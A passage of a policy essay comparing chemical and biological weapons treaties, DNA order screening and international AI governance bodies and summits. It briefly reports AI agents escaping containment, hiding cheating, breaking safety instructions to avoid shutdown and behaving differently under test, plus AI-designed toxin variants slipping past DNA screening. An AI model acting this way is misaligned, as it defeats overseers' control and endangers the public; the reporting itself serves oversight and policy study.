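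The companies also had a reputation to repair. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector whom Revill and colleagues quote, thought the industry accepted the treaty partly out of "historical guilt" over its role in chemical weapons. The industry also had recent reasons for embarrassment, since Iraq had used poison gas against Iran during the 1980s and European firms had links to Libya's attempts to make chemical weapons.

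In September 1989 the Australian government brought chemical manufacturers and 70 governments together in Canberra. Representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to help achieve a global ban on chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Producers had previously disagreed about inspections, and the pledge took months of private negotiation among American, European, Japanese and Australian firms. Developing countries were the last to agree, because they feared that a ban would hold back their economies. The pledge was not binding, and Libya and Syria boycotted the conference. Still, the pledge made it much harder to argue that industry would never accept inspectors.

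Diplomats still had to find out what an inspection would involve, and several governments held trial inspections at their own plants before there was a treaty. Australia (1989) reported on its national trial to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, and the conference's records also list Egyptian and French trials. Britain concentrated on military sites. Its trials, which a minister described to parliament (Hansard, 1989), tested "challenge inspections", which one country can demand when it suspects another of cheating.

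These British trials helped to develop a compromise called managed access, in which inspectors and their hosts negotiate how much the inspectors may see. A plant manager might turn off computers, lock up documents, cover sensitive equipment and specify where inspectors may take samples. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. Governments wanted this protection as much as companies did. The United States had called for inspections "anywhere, anytime" in the 1980s, but retreated after its officials considered what foreign inspectors might see at secret American sites.

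The treaty also sets stricter checks for some chemicals than for others. Armies used phosgene gas in the First World War, but it now has wide industrial uses. Plants that make it therefore face less intrusive checks than those working with chemicals on the treaty's two stricter lists, as DFAT's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* explains.

By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members had declared. It has been less effective against members that lie about their weapons. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and in the treaty's first quarter-century no country requested a challenge inspection.

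### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents according to their purpose instead of listing particular germs. Countries may not make or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful ends. A ban on particular germs would have stopped vaccine makers, who grow dangerous microbes in bulk. But an inspector can't easily observe a purpose, and the treaty provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, ran a secret weapons programme, and so did South Africa, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* recounts.

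After the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons, the treaty's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible ways to verify compliance. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, chaired its four sessions in 1992 and 1993. Members told the group to consider the question only "from a scientific and technical standpoint", much as the seismologists working on a nuclear test ban had kept to data formats.

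VEREX assessed 21 measures. Some work from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, collecting declarations from governments and taking satellite pictures. Others require a visit, during which inspectors might interview staff, audit records, identify key equipment, take samples or carry out medical examinations. For each measure, the experts considered whether it could distinguish permitted from forbidden work, how much money and staff it would require, and how it might affect trade secrets.

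VEREX's *Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts* (1993) concluded that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying, but that some measures would strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, especially in combination. For instance, inspectors could check a country's declaration during a visit. The experts also discussed two trial inspections, one by Canada and the Netherlands at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. Two trials among friendly governments are limited evidence, though, and the chemical weapons negotiators had many more trials to draw on.

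Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, again with Tóth as chair. Under the eventual draft, governments would declare relevant facilities, inspectors would visit some of them, and a country could ask for an investigation if it suspected cheating. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) explained that the aim was to make governments less certain they could hide forbidden work. This could discourage cheating even if some violations went undetected.

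Drug companies disliked the visits most. Their American trade association, PhRMA, argued that they had far more valuable secrets than makers of bulk chemicals. By one estimate, the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. PhRMA would accept inspections only after a specific accusation, and only if three quarters of the new organisation's governing council voted for one. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what was confidential. Companies could point to a bad experience in 1994, when the State Department mishandled a Russian visit to a Pfizer site in Indiana.

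Most European governments wanted random visits to declared sites. In January 1998 the Clinton administration ruled these out but proposed compulsory "clarification visits" to clear up doubts about a country's declaration. It had not consulted PhRMA. In July, industry leaders wrote to the president's national security adviser to oppose the clarification visits, Seachrist reported for the trade publication BioWorld.

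By 2001 the draft protocol contained more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. Tóth replaced it with a compromise text. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that over 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries had backed his text as the basis for a decision by the time the United States rejected it on 25 July. The American negotiator said that no changes could make the protocol work, and the talks collapsed.

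### Why only one treaty has inspectors

That negotiator was Donald Mahley, and his speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), contains the main technical argument against the protocol. He said that the chemical model "simply does not apply to biology". For economic reasons, only a limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive substances. Inspectors who find an undeclared plant of this kind therefore have reason to be suspicious. But the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that might be relevant to biological weapons. Inspectors could have visited only a small sample, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

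Tucker, who wanted a protocol, described the same difficulty. An army needs tons of sarin or mustard gas, which only a large plant can produce, but only a few kilograms of dried anthrax. A 50-litre fermentor could produce that much within weeks, so a country would not have to keep a stockpile that others could find.

This explains why biological inspectors would have caught less than chemical ones, but it doesn't show that they would have been useless. In Iraq, UN inspectors went through plant records and found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria, which was strong circumstantial evidence of a weapons programme. But Iraq had been defeated in war, and the inspectors had powers there that no government would accept voluntarily.

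Tucker put much of the blame on how the White House treated the drug companies. In 1998 he warned that their hostility could defeat the protocol in the Senate, and contrasted this with the chemical industry's role since 1978. The comparison is useful but not quite fair, because drug companies had more valuable secrets and less guilt than chemical companies. An earlier invitation might therefore have softened their opposition without ending it. Some people in the industry thought inspections could work. CSIS (2004), an American think tank, later recruited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections that would protect trade and defence secrets, but by then there was no negotiation for their plans to influence.

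The US government had its own reasons to resist. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted weaker inspections than the White House's national security staff did, and their quarrel left the American delegation without a negotiating position for three years. Mahley also warned that the protocol would put American biodefence secrets at risk. Six weeks after his speech, the *New York Times* reported that US agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Inspectors would have questioned these projects, although officials said the purpose was to understand the threat.

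Timing also mattered, because the Gulf War and the end of the Cold War sped up the chemical negotiations, while the biological talks reached their decisive moment a decade later. Revill and colleagues also cite a joint statement of May 2001 in which China, Iran, Pakistan and four other countries asked to return to the old bracketed draft. Tóth's text might therefore have failed even with American support.

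Biology probably limited how much inspections could have achieved, but politics left the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors. AI has something in common with both biological and chemical weapons. Developers train frontier models on thousands of expensive chips in large data centres, which are about as easy to recognise as a plant that makes chemical weapon ingredients. Using a finished model takes much less equipment, and the same model might help someone make a vaccine or a toxin. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of checking how companies train models than how people use them.

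### Scientific advice under the two treaties

The chemical treaty has a Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members help the OPCW keep up with new chemistry. The organisation's director-general appoints them from government nominees, but they serve as individuals. They can form temporary working groups with outside specialists. They advise the director-general, who passes their advice on to the member states. Only the states can change the rules.

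In 2013 the board reported that it had too little information to say whether Novichoks existed. Soviet chemists had reportedly developed this family of nerve agents in secret. Five years later, attackers used a Novichok against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and in 2019 member states added Novichoks to the treaty's lists. Independent scientists, however careful, can't assess what a government keeps secret. Advisers on AI have the same problem with information that companies don't share.

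In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, published an experiment showing how AI could help design chemical weapons. While preparing a talk for a Swiss government laboratory's conference on new technology and weapons, they took a model that steered drug design away from toxic molecules and reversed it to steer towards them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new ones predicted to be more toxic. The scientists made none of them, and producing such a substance would have been much harder than designing it. The OPCW has since held a global conference on AI, in Morocco in 2024, and its advisory board has a temporary working group on the subject.

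The biological convention has no such board. It has relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions from national delegations, as the International Science Council (2025) noted in a paper calling for a permanent mechanism. In 2022 the convention's members agreed to develop one, and another for international cooperation, which developing countries particularly wanted. They asked a working group to recommend how both should operate.

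By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had provisionally agreed on about 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by an independent observer. Under the draft, a review group would report to the member states every year on science and technology, and temporary working groups could study particular subjects. The experts would serve as individuals and declare conflicts of interest. Delegates had not settled what should happen if an expert hid a conflict, or how far the new bodies would have to work by consensus. Only the United States did not accept a proposed wording on the geographical and gender balance of the experts.

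Delegates still disagreed over bigger issues, mostly unrelated to scientific advice, such as who may contribute to a fund for cooperation and whether countries may refuse to export biological equipment and materials. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes the export question as deeply contested. Because the group works by consensus, any country can block the whole package, and if the package fails, no country is bound by what it provisionally accepted. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

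The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. In a video message that day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, pointed out that the convention still had no permanent body to assess scientific developments and no way to verify compliance. He also warned that AI and other technologies were making it easier to develop biological weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Any report the group agrees on will go to a conference of all members in 2027.

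For now, the convention's work on AI is limited to discussion. The working group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August session by mentioning reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. During the same session, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026) and the convention's support unit held two meetings with outside experts, partly on how to design the advisory mechanism. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures must cover risks from AI. A science body could alert governments to such risks sooner, but it would have no power to inspect a laboratory or an AI company.

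### Asilomar and mirror life

Scientists have sometimes restrained their own work without waiting for a treaty. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have respected the pause, although nobody could enforce it.

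In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow. Most were biologists, including some from the Soviet Union, but a few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists also came. Many of the biologists disliked the idea of rules, but the lawyers warned that laboratories could be sued if somebody fell ill, which helped persuade them to take the question more seriously.

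The participants agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the risk. These included physical containment, such as safety cabinets and sealed laboratories, and biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing the riskiest work, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

An advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) met the day after the conference closed and began turning these principles into guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976. Laboratories had to follow them to receive NIH money, while private companies could choose whether to comply. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

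The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but the resulting rules dealt with accidents and not misuse. At the time, the Soviet government was expanding a secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it.

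The success of Asilomar, which AI researchers often cite as a model, depended on conditions that don't exist in AI development. Few scientists needed to stop their experiments, commercial competition had barely begun, and one public funder could make the scientists' principles a condition of its grants. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but no leading company paused.

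In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. The scientists warned that it might escape many of the body's defences, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

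The scientists thought making a mirror cell would take at least a decade, and called on researchers not to try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. Stopping now means giving up relatively little, since nobody has a mirror bacterium on the market. Scientists find it harder to agree on where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the same research would also help someone build a complete mirror cell.

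### How companies screen orders for DNA

Voluntary restraint among scientists does not stop someone who wants to cause harm. But that person may need DNA, which many laboratories buy from companies that make it to order. Screening those orders is therefore one of the few practical checks on someone trying to turn a dangerous design, which an AI model might have supplied, into an organism.

To order DNA, a customer sends a supplier the sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T. The supplier's software compares it with databases of toxin genes and genes from dangerous microbes. The software also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce, because different strings of letters can produce the same protein. If the closest match is to something dangerous, the software flags the order.

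A specialist then looks at the flagged sequence. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous microbes share ordinary genes with their safe relatives. If the concern remains, the company checks the customer more closely than for a routine order. Staff confirm who the customer is, whether the institution exists and does this kind of work, and why it needs the sequence. They may also need an export licence. The company then fills the order or refuses it, and may report a suspicious customer to the police.

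A group of suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009. It sets a common screening procedure for its members, which it says account for about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which opened in Geneva in 2024, works on international standards and offers free screening software, which helps small suppliers that can't afford their own. The IGSC can expel a member, but neither body can compel an outsider to screen.

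Careful suppliers also lose business to careless ones, which is why many of them want governments to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

A customer can also divide an order among several companies, so that none sees the whole sequence, or buy a benchtop machine and make short pieces of DNA at home. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order. The fragments were harmless separately, and assembling a working virus from them takes considerable skill.

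AI protein design software creates another gap because it can rewrite a toxin's sequence to look unfamiliar while preserving the toxin's shape and perhaps its effect. A team at Microsoft used such software to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, only on a computer, and found that many got past existing screening tools. The team told the tools' makers privately and worked with them on improvements before publishing in October 2025. The improved tools caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to work. The team put IBBIS in charge of deciding who may see the sensitive data. It also warned that future AI tools might design harmful proteins unlike any in the databases, which screening by resemblance would miss.

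## Scientific assessments, AI summits and United Nations forums

AI already has two regular scientific assessments of a kind that the Biological Weapons Convention still lacks. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other comes from a scientific panel that the UN appointed in 2026. For both, researchers review the evidence and publish their findings shortly before ministers and diplomats meet. The scientists have worked fast, but the ministers and diplomats don't have to use the findings, and their meetings have drifted towards other subjects.

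### How the International AI Safety Report comes together

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit and gave it a secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, according to the UK government. The second came out in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

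Governments nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but they don't write or approve the text. The 2026 edition lists one adviser each from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union (EU) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency. Yoshua Bengio led the writing team of more than 30 people, most of them from universities, think tanks and research groups.

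Specialists review the early drafts. The government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI then read a full draft. This lets a company correct mistakes about its own products before publication, and also lobby for gentler wording. But the writers keep full discretion over the text and take up comments only "where appropriate", so neither a company nor a government can remove a finding.

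The writers do not have to negotiate a common position either. Where experts disagree, for instance on whether AI will help computer attackers more than defenders, the text describes the disagreement without resolving it. A disclaimer states that the contents do not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any supporting government.

The drawback is that a government can easily withhold its support. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed, while China, Britain and the EU supported it. The American refusal could not block publication, but it meant that the government with the most influence over leading AI companies had not endorsed the common set of facts.

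### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to focus on risks from the most capable systems. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN panel was going to cover the broader issues.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions that could help people make biological weapons, but that it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds them back. On cyberattacks, it cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for this. But models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer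 could test a model, find nothing alarming and release it with a dangerous capability that the test missed.

The evidence behind these judgements dates from before December 2025, and some of it soon became outdated. At that time, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites research in which the length of tasks agents could complete doubled every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase within a year.

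In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Those incidents don't seem to meet his report's definition of lost control, since people regained control. But they make the February assessment look less reassuring than when it came out.

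Bengio's team has tried to reduce the delay by publishing shorter "key updates" to the *International AI Safety Report* between editions. The first covered new capabilities, and the second, published in November 2025, covered safeguards. The updates help, but a diplomat who relies on the latest edition will usually be reading about models that companies have already replaced.

### The UN panel and its first report

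In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend policies. The resolution limits both bodies to civilian AI, so the panel cannot examine military escalation, or chemical and biological weapons where armed forces are involved.

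The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a United Nations (2026) media notice. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Germany, China and the United States have two members each, and Iran, Russia and Burkina Faso have one each. All serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate who in 2025 helped launch a public call for "red lines" on AI.

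The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March and released its findings on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) represents a "broad consensus", which means no member has to agree with every point. The panel postponed wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. It plans to release its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

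The panel's main conclusion on catastrophic risk is that AI's capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and there is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but the panel listed the size of this risk among the questions it could not yet answer.

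Its strongest new evidence concerned cyberattacks. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers with the same ability could exploit any flaws they found before developers did.

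The two assessments agree on most of this, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because they share people and sources. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the panel behind the other. Two more panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to his earlier report, which the panel cites repeatedly. The panel's main contribution is broader participation. A minister in Nairobi or Islamabad can now hear about these risks from a body that the General Assembly appointed and that includes scientists from the region.

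### What happened to the findings in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. At the report's launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres had told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Opening the Dialogue, he said the panel would provide evidence and the meeting must now provide direction, according to a UN record of his speech.

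The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance provided little direction on catastrophic risk. Its job is to discuss AI governance, and it ended with a summary by its co-chairs instead of a negotiated agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for governments and others to work together. The list does not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

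The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcript shows that the delegates did discuss safety, in a session on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" that lasted nearly three hours. But a summary written to find common ground among 163 delegations tends to keep points that few of them dispute.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay co-led the Dialogue's work on safety. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), the two wrote that scientists and diplomats were on "separate tracks", with no structured way to talk to one another. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a formal channel from the panel into the Dialogue before its next session, in New York in May 2027. They also want a trust fund to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups take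 part.

A formal channel would not remove American opposition. The day before the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed international bodies governing AI, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts. Because the objection is to who governs AI, better evidence alone is unlikely to change the US position.

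### Would a climate panel for AI work better?

People who propose scientific bodies for AI often have in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its member governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses the authors. After the authors draft a summary for policymakers, government delegates must agree on every line. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying research.

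| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | A team under an independent chair | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Hundreds of scientists from a pool of nominees |
| Governments' control of the text | They nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | None over the wording | They approve the summary line by line |
| Speed | Yearly, with shorter updates | Three months for the first report, then yearly | Roughly five to eight years for a full assessment |

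The IPCC's method gives governments a chance to remove findings that embarrass them. In 2014, they cut charts from one summary because the charts grouped greenhouse gas emissions by countries' income, which might have influenced who had to pay for reductions. Delegates reviewing an AI summary could likewise remove a finding about their own countries' companies. Speed matters even more, because a report on AI that took six years would describe systems that nobody used any longer.

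A government that has approved every line of a scientific report should find it harder to dispute the science later, but approval does not guarantee its later support. In October 2018, governments approved an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

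The IPCC wrote its 1.5°C report because climate negotiators had asked for it in 2015, so the scientists were answering a question that diplomats had already decided was important. The AI bodies lack such requests, but AI negotiators could start making them without adopting the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The UN panel can publish short briefs on particular subjects and has said that it is ready to take on tasks from member states. Its list of possible briefs so far includes the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control or biological weapons, either of which a government could ask it to examine.

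### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The four AI summits brought companies and governments into the same rooms, though each produced a different kind of agreement.

The 28 governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023 included the United States, China, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Company chiefs, researchers and civil society groups also attended. The governments signed a declaration that recognised dangers from the most advanced models, including misuse and loss of control, and called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". A smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that such models should undergo safety tests before release. Cuéllar writes that China joined this commitment, but the list Britain published did not include China.

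Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. A few leaders met online, and ministers from more countries met in person. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement agreeing to work on common thresholds for severe risk, such as a model helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or evading human oversight. Chinese officials attended but did not sign it. The statement was the most specific on catastrophic risk from any of the four summits. Sixteen companies also promised to publish safety plans, and several governments agreed to link their testing institutes.

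The Paris summit of February 2025, which France and India chaired, was much larger and had a broader agenda. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained little on catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against too much regulation, while the British government complained that the text was vague about governance and did not adequately address national security. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI.

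In February 2026 India hosted the first summit in a developing country. More than 80 governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, this time including the United States, China and Britain. Endorsing it was easy because the text was voluntary, dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits and contained no specific commitment on catastrophic risk. The next summit will be in Switzerland.

China has also been building its own forums. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva Dialogue, it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the organisation is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) describes China's partners as mainly from the Global South. In his keynote speech, President Xi Jinping presented AI as a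 public good. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) mentions that he also called that week for measures to prevent AI risks. However, the new organisation focuses mainly on infrastructure and training.

China's offer appealed partly because the G7 group of wealthy democracies had, according to The Next Web (2026), discussed a "trusted partner" framework for AI in June without consulting developing countries. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* argues that Beijing uses UN and other multilateral forums to steer AI governance towards its own model of state control. Both accounts may be right, because a country that needs computing power and training can accept Chinese help without sharing China's views on the internet.

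### Did the summits abandon safety?

The summits' titles suggest a change of focus, from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. Before the Paris summit, *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) argued that governments needed to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments. The official texts support this criticism. Ministers in Seoul promised to work out when a model becomes too dangerous, but the Paris and New Delhi declarations did not take that work further.

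Delegates at the Bletchley AI Safety Summit did not all share its focus on safety. Cuéllar reported at the time that some wanted more attention to bias, disinformation and jobs, while others wanted to ensure that developing countries benefited from the technology. Later hosts moved these concerns from the margins of the agenda to the centre.

Discussion of catastrophic risk continued at New Delhi, mostly outside the official declaration. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a side event at which Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said that developers should occasionally slow down or even pause to test their systems. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared the task to deciding how far other aircraft must stay behind an Airbus A380, whose wake can be dangerous. Officials needed a great deal of research and testing to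 set a safe distance. These conversations between policymakers and safety specialists were serious but produced no commitments.

Countries that care most about access reject the idea that it competes with safety. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw argued that safety for India and the Global South depends on inclusion and capable institutions, and that fair access to data and computing power is essential. The UN panel's figures show why these countries are frustrated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Some 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. A government without its own experts has to rely on a foreign company's assurance that a model is safe.

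According to the United Nations report, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages for which they had little training data than in English. This matters for catastrophic risk because anyone, anywhere, could exploit the weakness with a translation tool. Paying for safety tests in Amharic or Khmer would therefore also protect people in London. Smaller countries can pool such work, as Malaysia showed when it chaired the Southeast Asian group ASEAN in 2025 and set up a regional AI safety network. Malaysia's digital minister hopes the network will outlast the governments that created it.

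Widening access can conflict with safety when anyone can download a model's weights. Such models let a poorer country adapt AI to its own needs, keep sensitive data at home and avoid depending on a foreign supplier. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall a model after release. Investment in data centres can also widen access, but it doesn't protect anyone from a misused model. The critics are right that the summits lost their focus on catastrophic risk, but wrong if they blame the attention to access. Training more countries to test models would have served both access and safety, and the summits could also have kept working on Seoul's thresholds.

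### Military AI summits

The main AI summits largely left military AI to a separate series called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Its three meetings produced non-binding texts, and support shrank as the texts became more specific. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use at the first meeting, in The Hague in 2023. A year later in Seoul, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China, which have the most advanced military AI, did not sign.

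## Unofficial dialogues among scientists, companies and former officials

Scientists and former officials from the United States and China have discussed military AI in private since 2019. These Track 2 dialogues bind no government, but their organisers hope that officials will pick up the ideas, and some believe this has already happened. As with Pugwash, such claims are hard to check because the meetings are private.

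### How organisers run a Track 2 dialogue

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has published two guides for people who organise dialogues on advanced AI. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) takes much of its advice from studies of Pugwash and from handbooks by people who had run unofficial peace talks. The three writers had limited experience of AI dialogues, although Heide had just attended one, in a series run by the organisation Heide now leads.

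An organiser first needs money from a source that neither side distrusts. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. The organiser then looks for people with good contacts in the institutions he or she hopes to influence, and who will consider ideas outside their government's official position. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting experts from other countries too, so that Americans and Chinese are less inclined to treat the meeting as a contest. But most other countries with leading AI researchers are American allies, so the Chinese side could feel outnumbered. Singapore and Switzerland make good venues because they have fairly good relations with both China and the United States.

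Under the Chatham House rule, which the guide favours, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Organisers may also keep some names off the public list, since a scientist can suffer at home for meeting a rival's experts. They can't realistically hide the full list from governments and shouldn't try. Participants also need to know that some of the others have little influence over their employers. Otherwise, when a company ignores its scientist's advice, the scientist looks dishonest to the rest of the group.

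Once people are talking, the facilitator's main job is to notice why they are stuck. In one peace dialogue, each side thought its own politics was messy and the other side's was orderly, so each expected the other to move first. The facilitator broke the deadlock by pointing this out. A small working group can also help if its members have something in common. Indian and Pakistani submariners, for instance, might make progress where a larger group from the two countries could not.

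Participants may then draft a public statement. If experts from both countries sign it, they weaken an argument made in both capitals that safety measures are pointless because the other side won't take them. But Guest and colleagues expected most of a dialogue's influence to come later and in private, when participants talk to the organisations they work for or advise.

Track 1.5 dialogues include officials, so ideas can reach governments more directly. In August 2026, Chinese government agencies and think tanks met the Asia Society and other American participants in Beijing for the third round of one such dialogue, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The agenda covered AI, trade and political trust.

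### What participants could give away

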